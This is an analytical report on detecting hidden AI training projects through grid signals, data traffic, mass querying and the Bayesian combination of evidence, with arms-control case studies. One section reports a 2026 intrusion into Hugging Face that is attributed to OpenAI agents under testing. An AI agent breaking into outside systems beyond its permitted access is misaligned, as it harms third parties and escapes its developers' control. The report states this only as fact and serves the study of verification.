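The chip's own sensors provide some of the same information, but the operator controls the software that reports it. An outside probe avoids that problem but requires access to the hardware, probably for as long as the monitoring lasts. A probe on one chip in a cluster of 10,000 also gives no certainty about the others, so inspectors would need to choose chips at random and keep the operator from knowing in advance which ones.

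### What the grid records

Large training sites can be noticeable from the grid, without any meter on site. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites monitoring reports that link AI data centres to grid oscillations near one cycle per second. NERC, which oversees North American grid reliability, says that a large site's demand may fall by 300 MW within moments when a phase of training ends, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates 'high likelihood, high impact' grid risks*. Grid operators want to find such swings because they can damage power stations. The US Department of Energy describes a recent technical report on how well current instruments detect them.

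Swings in power can be difficult to interpret. Vanfretti (2026) studied unexpected swings at a substation that supplies data centres on Dominion Energy's grid. They appeared after a nearby line failed, and at first looked like instability in the grid. Records over a longer period showed that the load was repeatedly rising and falling. A training run would cause this, but so might other equipment that regularly switches on and off.

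Very large changes in power demand can also have nothing to do with the chips' work. Henry's *Large Load Risk* describes an event on 22 July 2026, when many data centres in Northern Virginia switched to backup power after a fault on a transmission line. The grid lost about 3,000 MW of demand and its frequency rose suddenly. A distant observer could have detected the event without learning whether any chip was training a model.

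The absence of swings is weaker evidence still, because operators have good reasons to remove them. Meta's 150 MW cluster of about 83,000 chips produced large power pulses during training until the company used software to smooth the load. Ardestani and colleagues report that this removed the pulses completely. If only three in ten large training sites still produced visible swings, finding none would lower the odds that a site is being used for training by just 30 per cent. A meter closer to the chips can help if batteries smooth the load, but not if the chips themselves do it, as at Meta.

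### One run at several sites

A training run spread across several data centres might make their loads move together. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose a way to detect this from the one-second readings that grid operators already collect at substations. They remove slow changes from each site's load and calculate how much of the remaining variation follows a single shared pattern. If every pair of sites has the same correlation ρ, the result for N sites is:

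synchronisation index = [1 + (N − 1) × ρ] ÷ N

For three sites with uncorrelated loads, the index is 0.33. It rises to 0.67 if the correlation between each pair is 0.5, and to 1 if the loads move together exactly. The calculation also shows which sites contribute most to the shared pattern.

This method could help detect a project that divides its work among modest clusters that each look unremarkable. It might show that two sites with different owners are working on the same task, which neither site's records would reveal on their own. However, Chaudhary and colleagues tested it only on a simulated grid with three AI data centres. Hot weather can make unrelated cooling systems work harder at the same time, and distributed training that exchanges results only occasionally would produce fewer shared movements. An analyst would also need readings from every relevant grid operator, including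 foreign ones if the sites are in different countries.

### Data traffic and what encryption leaves visible

Sites that train a model together must exchange a lot of data. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, and two sites exchange a full set of updates every minute. The link between them must carry about 33 gigabytes a second in each direction. If 10,000 chips served users instead, each producing 1,000 fragments of text a second at four bytes per fragment, their output would be only 40 megabytes a second. With these invented but reasonable figures, training needs about 800 times as much traffic as serving users.

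Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to control known sites. Inspectors could limit the connections into and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that text could pass but the group could not efficiently join a larger training run. This would prevent the forbidden use without anyone having to read the data.

Encryption hides the content of a transfer, but a network company can still record the two ends of the connection, the time and the amount of data. Regular exchanges of similar size in both directions, day and night for a month, would be suspicious but not proof, because cloud companies constantly copy databases between sites. If the project owns a private cable, network companies may have no record of the transfers.

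Network traffic is also much better evidence of cooperation between sites than of training within one building, where the machines exchange data over internal cables. The training data has to come from outside, but a large collection of text might fill only tens of terabytes, which someone could deliver on a few boxes of disks.

### Mass querying of other companies' models

Some traces of AI development appear on a competitor's computers. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one, and may need to send it millions of questions. The company running the more capable model can see the accounts, the payments and the pattern of questions, even if it knows nothing about the developer's data centre.

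In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, accusing Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities in this way. Mahmood (2026) told the committee about the accusation in April, in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. He also cited Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

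The count averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach, so coordination between accounts is more informative than any single account's activity. Companies that test models or resell access may also send huge numbers of questions, and some distillation has the model owner's permission.

Mass querying is good evidence that somebody is collecting material to train a model, but it reveals little about how much computing power they have. Even at 1,000 words each, 16 million exchanges contain only 16 billion words, compared with the trillions that developers use to train large models. The accusations also concern well-known companies, so they suggest concealed methods rather than concealed projects. Outsiders cannot verify most of the attribution because the accusers, who compete with the accused, hold the records.

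Mahmood finds further evidence of distillation in the Chinese models themselves. They have trailed American models by a fairly steady seven months, which he considers very unlikely without distillation. That claim seems too strong, because learning from published research could also produce a steady delay. He also points out that DeepSeek's V3 model often identifies itself as ChatGPT. This suggests that its training data included ChatGPT's answers, but DeepSeek could have collected some of them from public web pages.

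### When an unreleased model acts outside the laboratory

An unreleased model's actions on outside computers can reveal that it exists. Two incidents in 2026 show that outsiders may learn of such actions in very different ways.

The first was an intrusion between 11 and 13 July at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own AI agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August that also attributed the intrusion to agents OpenAI had been testing.

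In the second incident, an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June. The Australian government did not learn of this until September. A trace had existed for about three months by then, but the government had learned nothing about the model from it.

An intrusion alone is weak evidence of an unreleased model, because skilled people, or people using a released model, can also break into computers. In the Hugging Face case, the victim established within days that something had happened, but it was the developer that connected the incident to its own agents. A state with a hidden project would have strong reasons not to disclose such a connection. Operational evidence is the best evidence of what machines are doing, but it may last only as long as the activity, and identifying who is responsible usually requires records that the suspect controls.

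## Combining evidence from different families

Heat can show that machines are running, and ownership records may identify a company, but neither shows both, so it should help to have the two together. According to a course project published by AI Safety Fundamentals, a developer might mask individual signatures, but several of them together make large-scale training detectable. This is broadly right, but some extra traces are far more useful than others.

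### The argument for combination

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each family of evidence has its own innocent explanations.
2. Few innocent activities leave traces in all four families.
3. If traces from all four families turn up at one site, few innocent explanations therefore remain.

The table tests the premises on five lawful activities. The entries are judgements.

| Lawful activity | Large cooling plant (facility) | Delivery of AI chips (resource-flow) | Hiring of AI specialists (organisational) | Heat day and night (operational) |
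|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold store | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Often | No | No | Yes |
| Web-hosting data centre | Yes | Few | Few | Yes |
| University supercomputer | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial AI data centre | Yes | Yes | Yes, often at another address | Yes |

Evidence from different families is only partly independent. Any site that needs a large cooling plant also gives off heat, so facility and operational evidence often have the same innocent explanations. Chip deliveries and specialist hiring add more information, because a cold store or a cryptocurrency mine is unlikely to need either.

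The second premise holds for sites that have nothing to do with AI, but it fails for lawful AI sites, which leave the same traces as hidden ones because they do the same work. Agreement across the families is therefore good evidence that a site is an AI data centre but poor evidence that it is a hidden one. To show that it is hidden, an analyst needs evidence of concealment, such as the site's absence from a list of declared data centres or a planning application that describes it as a furniture warehouse.

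The argument also depends on a hidden project leaving traces in all four families, but undeclared use of a known data centre, for example, may leave traces in fewer. An analyst who required all four would miss such projects, so two or three may have to be enough.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst is studying 200 buildings that appear on no list of declared or publicly known data centres, and expects one of them to contain a hidden AI cluster that is now running. The odds for any one building are 1 to 199. The analyst then learns four things about one of the buildings:

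| Evidence | Family | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A large cooling plant stands beside a small hall | Facility | 10 |
| Last year's electricity bills equal a steady load of 10 MW | Resource-flow | 5 |
| The owner received a shipment of AI chips | Resource-flow | 8 |
| The owner hired several specialists in large training runs | Organisational | 6 |

All these numbers are invented. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratios:

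(1 ÷ 199) × 10 × 5 × 8 × 6 = 12.1

Odds of 12.1 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 92 per cent. But this calculation assumes conditional independence, which means that once the truth about the building is known, none of the four observations helps to predict another. The cooling plant and the electricity bills violate this assumption, because a cryptocurrency mine would explain both.

The correct ratio for the electricity takes account of what the analyst already knows. With H for the hidden cluster, A for the cooling plant and B for the electricity bills, the combined ratio is:

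[P(A | H) ÷ P(A | not H)] × [P(B | H and A) ÷ P(B | not H and A)]

Suppose 90 per cent of hidden clusters of this size would have such bills, compared with 18 per cent of the other buildings. Taken alone, the bills give a ratio of 90 ÷ 18, or 5. But few of the other buildings have a large cooling plant beside a small hall, and most of those that do are cryptocurrency mines. If 75 per cent of that smaller group have such bills, the ratio is 90 ÷ 75, or 1.2. That lowers the odds to 2.9 to 1, a probability of about 74 per cent.

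Then a thermal satellite passes over the building several times on clear nights and finds no heat. Suppose this would happen 16 per cent of the time if a cluster were running, perhaps because the operator pumps the heat into a river, and 80 per cent of the time otherwise. The ratio is 0.2, and the probability falls to about 37 per cent. A mine that closed in the spring would now explain the cooling plant, last year's bills and the cold roof, though not the chips or the specialists. (If the bills and the thermal images covered the same month, the analyst should suspect an error in one of them, since 10 MW of electricity has to come out as heat somewhere.)

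Multiplying the ratios also multiplies any errors in them. If the analyst overestimated each of the four original ratios by a factor of two, the first answer should have been 43 per cent instead of 92. An analyst who already finds the building suspicious might easily overestimate every ratio.

The starting odds of hidden AI development are also uncertain, because there is no record of past cases comparable to the one for nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) assumes a 5 per cent chance each year of a covert attempt to build nuclear weapons. That figure can at least be compared with the number of clandestine efforts uncovered since 1991, which is four by its count.

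### The chance that a whole search succeeds

A similar problem affects estimates of how likely a search is to find a project at all. Suppose a government has four ways of finding one: satellites (a 30 per cent chance), chip records (40 per cent), electricity data (20 per cent) and human sources (30 per cent). If they are independent, the chance that all four miss it is:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.235

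The government would then find the project about 76 per cent of the time, even though no single method reaches 50. Now suppose that half of all projects are careful and half are careless:

| | Satellites | Chip records | Electricity data | Human sources | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless projects | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% | 95% |
| Careful projects | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 34% |
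| Average | 30% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 65% |

Each method still finds the same share of projects on average, but together the four now find only about 65 per cent, because they tend to find the same careless projects. About 93 per cent of the projects that all four miss are careful ones, so a second search with similar methods would find less than 65 per cent of them.

Size, as well as carefulness, might make detection chances rise and fall together. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that smaller facilities employ fewer people and have a lower public profile, so a small cluster is harder to find through human sources as well as from orbit. They expect combining independent methods to improve detection, but leave open whether any combination could reliably find clusters well below 10,000 H100-equivalents.

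Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as "largely independent". That seems fair for a network tap and a whistleblower, but less so for the layers that rely on staff. They say that whistleblower programmes depend on how many accomplices the violator has and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on how well those accomplices lie. A small, loyal and well-rehearsed team would therefore weaken both. Baker and colleagues also find that earlier research does little to clarify how to combine mechanisms so that they cover weak points without creating new vulnerabilities.

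Nobody has measured how likely real hidden projects are to be detected. *Additional research for Plan A*, a set of notes accompanying a scenario for governing AI, acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. A single figure for the chance of finding a hidden project therefore deserves little trust unless whoever produced it also explains what they assumed about correlation.

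### Is one detection enough?

A violator who wants to stay hidden has to avoid every detector, since the verifier needs only one to work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* therefore argues for layering many detectors. It borrows the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who describe an adversary that will not cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain.

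If the chance of detection is 76 per cent, the loss from being caught has to be only about 1.3 times the gain from cheating to deter it. But a careful project in the example has a 34 per cent chance of being detected, so the loss has to be nearly three times the gain. A government confident in its own discipline would presumably use the 34 per cent figure when deciding whether to cheat.

A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* objects that one detection is enough only if an alarm really means cheating. This objection is serious for a search of ordinary buildings. Suppose each of the four methods wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 20,000 buildings in the earlier search, and their errors are independent. Raising an alarm on a single flag would produce about 790 false alarms, while requiring flags from two different methods would reduce that to about 12.

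The stricter rule, which requires methods to agree, also misses more projects. It catches about 70 per cent of careless projects but only 5 per cent of careful ones. So it makes little sense to require agreement before investigating further. It is better to follow up single flags with modest checks and require agreement before drastic action.

### How combination misleads

One simple mistake is to count the same source more than once. Suppose a defector tells two intelligence services about a hidden cluster, and one of them briefs a newspaper. That produces three reports, each apparently with a likelihood ratio of 6. Multiplying them gives 216, but the correct ratio is about 6 because all three reports come from the same defector. Analysts can avoid this error by tracing every report back to its original observer.

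The same caution applies to a single witness whose account covers several families of evidence. Suppose an insider gives such an account of 10 per cent of hidden projects, and somebody invents one about 1 per cent of innocent sites. The whole account then has a likelihood ratio of 10, however many families it covers. Its details strengthen the evidence only if they would be difficult to invent or the analyst can check them against other sources.

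When two traces share an innocent explanation, as the cooling plant and the electricity bills did, the analyst needs an observation that would be unlikely if that explanation were true. More evidence of the same sort will not distinguish the possibilities. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) gives an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, had an identical first stage, but the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. For a suspected cryptocurrency mine, the equivalent might be inspecting the chips, since bitcoin-mining chips can do little else.

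Searching only for confirmation can make an innocent site look suspicious. Suppose a list has 20 suspicious features, each of which 10 per cent of innocent sites have. If the features are independent, about 13 per cent of innocent sites will have at least four of them. An analyst who reports only the features that are present could make any of these sites look like a hidden project. It helps to write the list before looking, and to count each missing feature as evidence against a hidden project if such a project would probably have had it.

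Traces may also belong to different places or times. A customs record may show that chips arrived in a city with five possible data centres. If there is a one-in-five chance that the shipment went to the suspected building, and it is otherwise irrelevant, a likelihood ratio of 8 falls to 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.4. An announced opening date is a poor basis for matching a building with a delivery of chips, because FAS found inconsistencies between company announcements and activity on the ground at both sites it studied.

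Finally, somebody may have planted the evidence. A rival government might want an accusation to succeed, or a violator might want inspectors to waste their visits on a decoy. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will flood the information environment with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important. Invoices, job advertisements and staff profiles are easy to forge, and one forger could produce a set that agrees perfectly. Physical traces are harder to fake. To imitate the heat of a 10 MW cluster, a forger would have to release about 10 MW of heat for as long as anyone might be watching. Agreement between documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a document and a physical trace.

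### Which pairs add most

Wasil and colleagues describe the weaknesses of each of their verification methods and the other methods that could compensate. They compare the combination to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes seldom line up. The table summarises the part most relevant to hidden projects.

| Method | Main weaknesses | What could compensate |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite imagery | The site may be underground or camouflaged | Intelligence on construction, staff movements and communications; energy monitoring; chips that report their location |
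| Energy monitoring | Unproven in practice; other heavy users look similar; detailed data is hard to get | Customs records of computing equipment entering the area |
| Customs data | The country may make its own chips; lawful and unlawful purchases look alike | Inspections of chip factories; chips that report their location |
| Financial intelligence | Many purchases have lawful uses; banking secrecy | Customs records of the goods; insiders who can explain the payments |
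| Whistleblowers | Reports may be incomplete, biased or false; fear of retaliation | Other intelligence; financial records; an inspection guided by the report |
| National intelligence | Secret sources are a poor basis for open discussion | Satellite images and financial records |
| Data centre inspections | The host must agree, and may have time to hide a violation | Whistleblowers who tell inspectors what to look for; chips that report their location |

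Wasil and colleagues don't estimate how much each pairing would help, which depends on its purpose. Some pairs are good at finding projects that one method would miss, while others are better at ruling out innocent explanations for something already found. Energy monitoring usefully supplements satellite images when a data centre is underground, because electricity still has to reach it. It adds much less when an image already shows a large cooling plant, as in the worked example.

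Images and chip records are probably the best pair of evidence for establishing that a site is an AI data centre. A photograph can locate a building but not identify its chips. Sales records can identify chips, although they often don't show where the chips ended up. Each kind of evidence also has innocent explanations that don't account for the other. A cooling plant may belong to a cold store, which has no need for AI chips, and the buyer of the chips may be a dealer, who has no need for a cooling plant. Hiding one kind of evidence also does little to hide the other.

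The kinds of evidence worth combining depend on the question. Chip records and evidence about a company's ownership can help show who controls a cluster. A reliable chip count and a fast power meter would be the strongest pair for showing that a large training run took place, though the meter requires access to the site. An insider's account is useful alongside almost any physical evidence. The insider may know the purpose of the work, which physical evidence rarely reveals, and investigators can check the account against a photograph of the place the insider described.

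Hiding one kind of evidence sometimes makes another easier to detect. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that training runs on 100,000 H100-equivalents are technically feasible underwater, but only under demanding conditions. Such a site would be very hard to detect once built, but building it would require a large marine operation. Big training runs also currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which might be clearly detectable. By contrast, a data centre disguised as an ordinary industrial building can receive deliveries and staff without attracting much attention, but it may be easier to find after construction. Searching both during and after construction makes it harder for a violator to choose a design that escapes detection.

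### Letting one family direct the search in another

Evidence from one family can also help an analyst decide where to look for evidence from another. Suppose that 10,000 chips are missing from a company's declared sites. The company's ownership records reveal a subsidiary that controls three industrial buildings, and the analyst judges that there is a 50 per cent chance the chips are in one of them. Each building then has a one-in-six chance of containing the chips, or odds of 1 to 5.

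In the earlier search of 20,000 buildings, an alarm had a likelihood ratio of 95 but was right only about 2 per cent of the time. At one of these three buildings, the same alarm would raise the odds to 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent. The test is no better than before, but the company's records have directed it to buildings where a cluster is far more likely. (This assumes that whatever made the analyst suspect the buildings doesn't also cause false alarms.)

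The best order for using these methods depends on the size of the project. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend screening first with satellite images for facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, then using other methods to corroborate what the images show. The search for a cluster of 1,000 would have to begin with a lead that supplies an address, such as a witness, a service contract or a missing shipment, before it made sense to examine the building closely.

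Following leads also skews the evidence, because analysts find the most where they look hardest. If a government investigates only companies with foreign directors, every project it finds will have foreign directors, and the pattern will seem to justify the policy. Checking some randomly chosen buildings would show whether the leads are better than chance.

### When the evidence justifies action

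Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what should trigger a response to a suspected violation. There is no agreed standard for hidden AI development, so the probabilities below are judgements.

| Action | Harm if the suspicion is wrong | Reasonable probability | Evidence usually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer look | Staff time and the price of new images | 1 to 5% | One unexplained trace |
| Inspection request | Diplomatic friction; exposure of lawful secrets | 20 to 50% | At least two traces with different innocent explanations, from the same place and period |
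| Public accusation | Damage to the agreement and to the accuser's credibility | 95% or more | Evidence of use, control and breach as well, from sources the accuser can reveal |

A 37 per cent probability that a hidden cluster is running in the worked example's building would justify an inspection request, but not an accusation. Even the original estimate of 92 per cent would not have justified an accusation. It also did not cover who controlled the cluster or whether it broke a rule.

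The strength of the response should also depend on the suspected violation. Wasil and colleagues suggest that small-scale chip smuggling warrants a weaker reaction than an unauthorised training run. A government might therefore send a private query about a missing shipment on evidence far too weak to justify suspending a treaty.

In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, Daley (2026) describes how the middle step might work under an agreement. A jointly run technical body would compare records of chip use with inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a violation, the body would request managed access, a form of inspection that lets the host protect unrelated secrets. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Settling this early seems wise, because governments would otherwise argue about the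 standard of proof after they knew whom it would hurt.

An inspection request does not always have to identify a single building. Wasil and colleagues note that an inspection under the nuclear test-ban treaty, which has not entered into force, could cover up to 1,000 square kilometres. A similar rule for AI would allow inspectors to act on evidence that points to a town or an industrial district. They would still need enough access to tell a computing cluster from a cold-storage warehouse. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) stresses that verification tools are not all equal, and considers the depth of access as well as the number of inspection mechanisms.

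The suspected state may refuse. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume a refusal to indicate a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. A refusal is useful but limited evidence. If 90 per cent of violators would refuse, and 30 per cent of innocent states would also refuse to protect military secrets in the building, the likelihood ratio is 3. The probability in the worked example would rise from 37 to about 63 per cent, still far too low to support an accusation. But if the agreement makes refusal a procedural violation, the other parties can respond to the refusal itself without proving what is in the building.

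Panda argues that good verification should help governments avoid worst-case thinking. American planners, for instance, never really stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. A government that thought this way about AI would treat every guarded building with a large substation as a hidden project until its owner proved otherwise.

The obvious reply is that a missed project may cost far more than a false alarm. This has some force, and a simple formula shows how much. Let F be the harm of acting on a false suspicion and M the harm that acting would prevent if the suspicion is true. Acting is worthwhile when the probability exceeds:

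F ÷ (F + M)

If a hidden project would do 99 times as much harm as a false accusation, and an accusation would prevent all of that harm, the threshold for making one is a 1 per cent probability that the project exists. A government using this threshold would have accused the building's owner long ago.

The flaw in this argument is that the government could inspect before accusing. An immediate accusation prevents only the extra harm that the project would do during the delay. If that is 1 per cent of the total harm, M is about equal to F, and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. If the violator could finish a dangerous model in that time, raising the extra harm to 20 per cent of the total, the threshold falls to about 5 per cent. High stakes are therefore mainly a reason to make inspections fast.

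Repeated false accusations would also increase F. A government that made an accusation whenever the probability reached 1 per cent could expect to be wrong about 99 times for each time it was right, and other states would probably stop believing it before it made a correct accusation. At the other extreme, the 95 per cent standard makes sense if a false accusation would do about 19 times as much harm as waiting, for instance because it would end the agreement.

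## What arms-control cases show about combined evidence

Examples of combined evidence are better documented for nuclear and biological weapons than for AI, because governments have published some of what they believed and later investigations have checked it. Evidence from several families led American officials to a correct conclusion about a reactor in Syria, but a collection that looked much like it led them to a false conclusion about Iraq. Test-ban negotiators in 1963 instead had to agree in advance how much doubt they could accept.

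### A hidden reactor in Syria

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building near Al Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. The following April, US officials told reporters why they believed it had contained a nuclear reactor. The transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), describes an investigation that took about six years.

As with the gap in publications that Flyorov noticed, the early clues concerned people. Information from 2001 indicated contacts between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrians, and older reports suggested that these had begun as early as 1997. By 2003 analysts thought the cooperation was probably nuclear because of who was taking part, but they did not know what the project was or where it was located. They also had evidence from resource flows. In 2002 North Korean officials were buying equipment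 for an undisclosed site in Syria and looking for a component of a gas-cooled reactor. Reports in 2005 narrowed the location to one region, and analysts searching satellite images of it found a large, unexplained building near the Euphrates.

The satellite images did not settle what the building was, because it was already complete on the outside and no massive power supply, ventilation or cooling system was visible. Thin outer walls and a light roof hid the shape of the reactor hall. In spring 2007, the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken from the ground, some from inside the building during its construction. They showed a steel-lined concrete vessel and an array of vertical tubes for fuel and control rods. Analysts matched the windows, doors and a ventilation duct with the satellite images, so they could be confident that the photographs showed the same building.

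The satellite image showed where the building was but not what it was for. The interior photographs showed its purpose, but on their own they could have been taken anywhere, so both kinds of image were needed. Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008), a blog post from outside government, likewise treated news of the interior photographs as the first real evidence that the building was a reactor.

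The reactor never ran, so it left no operational evidence. The officials judged that the reactor needed no further visible construction after early August 2007 and could have started at any time, although weeks or months of testing were likely.

Syria denied the allegations. The Washington Times (2008) reported that President Bashar al-Assad asked why a nuclear site would stand in the open without anti-aircraft guns. The argument is weak, because a builder who wants a site to look unimportant would leave the guns out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promised to investigate, and in 2011 it concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its conclusion matters because the American officials would not say how they had acquired the photographs and openly hoped that publishing them would help their diplomacy with North Korea, Iran and Syria.

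### Four claims from one body of evidence

The officials had given the president four conclusions, with different levels of confidence at the time of the strike:

| Claim | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building held a nuclear reactor | Interior photographs that matched the satellite images | High |
| North Korea and Syria were cooperating on nuclear work | A decade of visits and contacts | High |
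| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | A similar design, procurement, a cargo in 2006, officials in the area | Medium, higher after the strike |
| The reactor was for a weapons programme | No other plausible use for the plutonium | Low |

The evidence for the third claim had another possible explanation. In their video, the officials stressed that only North Korea had built such a reactor in the past 35 years. A reporter objected that the design came from Calder Hall, an old British reactor, and had long been available, so Syria might have obtained it without help. An official replied by citing a decade of evidence of cooperation, and activity since the strike that suggested North Koreans had worked at the site.

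The fourth claim rested on elimination. The reactor had no equipment for generating electricity and was ill-suited to research, which left producing plutonium for weapons as the remaining purpose. But the officials had found no reprocessing plant in the region to extract the plutonium, and they had nothing to add about a Syrian weapons programme.

They said they believed all four claims, and that labels such as "low confidence" described how much evidence supported each one. This is an unusual use of the word, and a reader could easily mistake it for a low probability. A reader could also overestimate the evidence. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued on the same day, said there was good reason to believe that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. Someone who read only that sentence would not have learned how little direct evidence there was of a weapons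 programme.

The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that Syria had to report the planning and construction of any nuclear facility, according to VOA. Proof of an undeclared reactor was therefore enough to establish a breach, without proof of the weakest claim, which was about what Syria wanted the reactor for.

### The aluminium tubes

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the presidential WMD Commission's report, explains how they reached this conclusion. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found that Iraq had not tried to restore its ability to make nuclear weapons since 1991.

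The estimate drew on three of the four families:

| Evidence | Family | How it seemed to fit | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for high-strength aluminium tubes | Resource-flow | Rotors for centrifuges that enrich uranium | Best explained by 81-millimetre rockets |
| Attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines | Resource-flow | Other centrifuge equipment | No sign that they were for a nuclear programme |
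| Nuclear scientists brought back together | Organisational | A team for the new programme | Some kept useful skills, but expertise had decayed |
| New buildings at a site called Al-Tahadi | Facility | A factory for the magnets | Images revealed little about their purpose |

The tubes were the main evidence. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, while the Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for rockets. The answer was available, because Iraq had declared a rocket to inspectors in 1996 that used tubes of the same material and dimensions. The army's rocket specialists told the CIA that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, but they did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket's tubes. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that the Iraqi one was based on, the agency declined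 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The number of tubes Iraq sought also made centrifuges a less likely use. Producing one bomb a year would have taken 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this size, but Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, more than any country trying to acquire the bomb had ever run. The order was unremarkable for a rocket factory. According to the British inquiry's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Butler, Chilcot and colleagues, 2004), Iraq had declared a stock of well over 50,000 such tubes, and its rocket plant had used almost twice that number between 1989 and 1996.

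Iraq said that its aluminium tubes were for rockets, and American analysts called this a cover story. Suppose Iraq would have said so 95 per cent of the time if it were secretly building centrifuges, and nearly always if it were building rockets. The statement would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.95 for centrifuges over rockets, which makes it almost worthless as evidence for rockets and no evidence at all for centrifuges. The WMD Commission found that analysts counted both confirming and contradictory facts as support, so nothing could have disproved their theory.

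The supporting evidence looked stronger beside the tubes than it did alone. Magnets have many uses, and the reports about the magnet factory linked it to missiles. But an analyst who already believed Iraq was building centrifuges could see the magnets as parts for them, the scientists as their designers and the new buildings as their factory. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, partly because of reports, based on forged documents, that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. Most agencies agreed on the conclusion while disagreeing about the main evidence for it, and a policymaker could easily have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation.

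The rocket explanation also left some details unexplained. Iraq had specified the tubes more precisely than a rocket seemed to need, yet just before the war it was accepting less precise ones from its own factories. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. Innocent projects have unexplained details too, so an analyst who requires an innocent explanation for every detail will end up suspecting almost every project.

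### Curveball

The same estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. That judgement rested largely on "Curveball", an Iraqi chemical engineer who fabricated an account of mobile laboratories for making the weapons. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not let the Americans do so directly. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Department circulated almost 100 reports from him.

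Curveball's hundred reports were a single source, but they seemed like more. The WMD Commission observes that a daily stream of reports on a topic gives an impression of confirmation even when the reports share an origin. The estimate also drew on a second source, whom American intelligence had already identified as a fabricator. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons, a claim that relied mainly on Curveball, according to the National Security Archive.

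British intelligence received similar reports through a foreign service, apparently from the same man. Until 2002 its assessments noted that nobody had corroborated them. That September, a new informant described mobile fermentation equipment that was supposedly for making a protein supplement. The informant found the equipment suspicious but did not connect it with weapons. Butler and colleagues call this "a degree of corroboration". The government's public dossier went further and said that recent intelligence confirmed that the mobile facilities existed. The second account supported the claim that Iraq had mobile fermenters, but it was not reliable evidence of their purpose.

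The reports also changed as they were passed on. In Curveball's original account, the laboratories produced a wet slurry, which would not have kept long enough to stockpile. The version that reached British intelligence got this detail wrong, so it seemed to support a claim about weapons stockpiles that even the original account did not support.

Curveball's claims and the tubes concerned different weapons, so neither was direct evidence for the other. They were connected by the assumption that Iraq was rebuilding all its forbidden programmes. Each made that assumption look safer, and analysts then used it to interpret the next ambiguous report. Analysts had reason to assume this. In 1991 inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far larger than any intelligence service had thought, and analysts were determined not to miss another one. The WMD Commission accepts that the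 hypothesis was reasonable but criticises analysts for coming to hold it so firmly that they in effect required proof that Iraq did not have the weapons.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The shaking from an underground explosion is operational evidence under the sorting rule, but seismologists could not always tell it from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the suspected sites. Daley recounts in War on the Rocks that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

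Unlike the other two cases, this one has no accusation that later proved true or false. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

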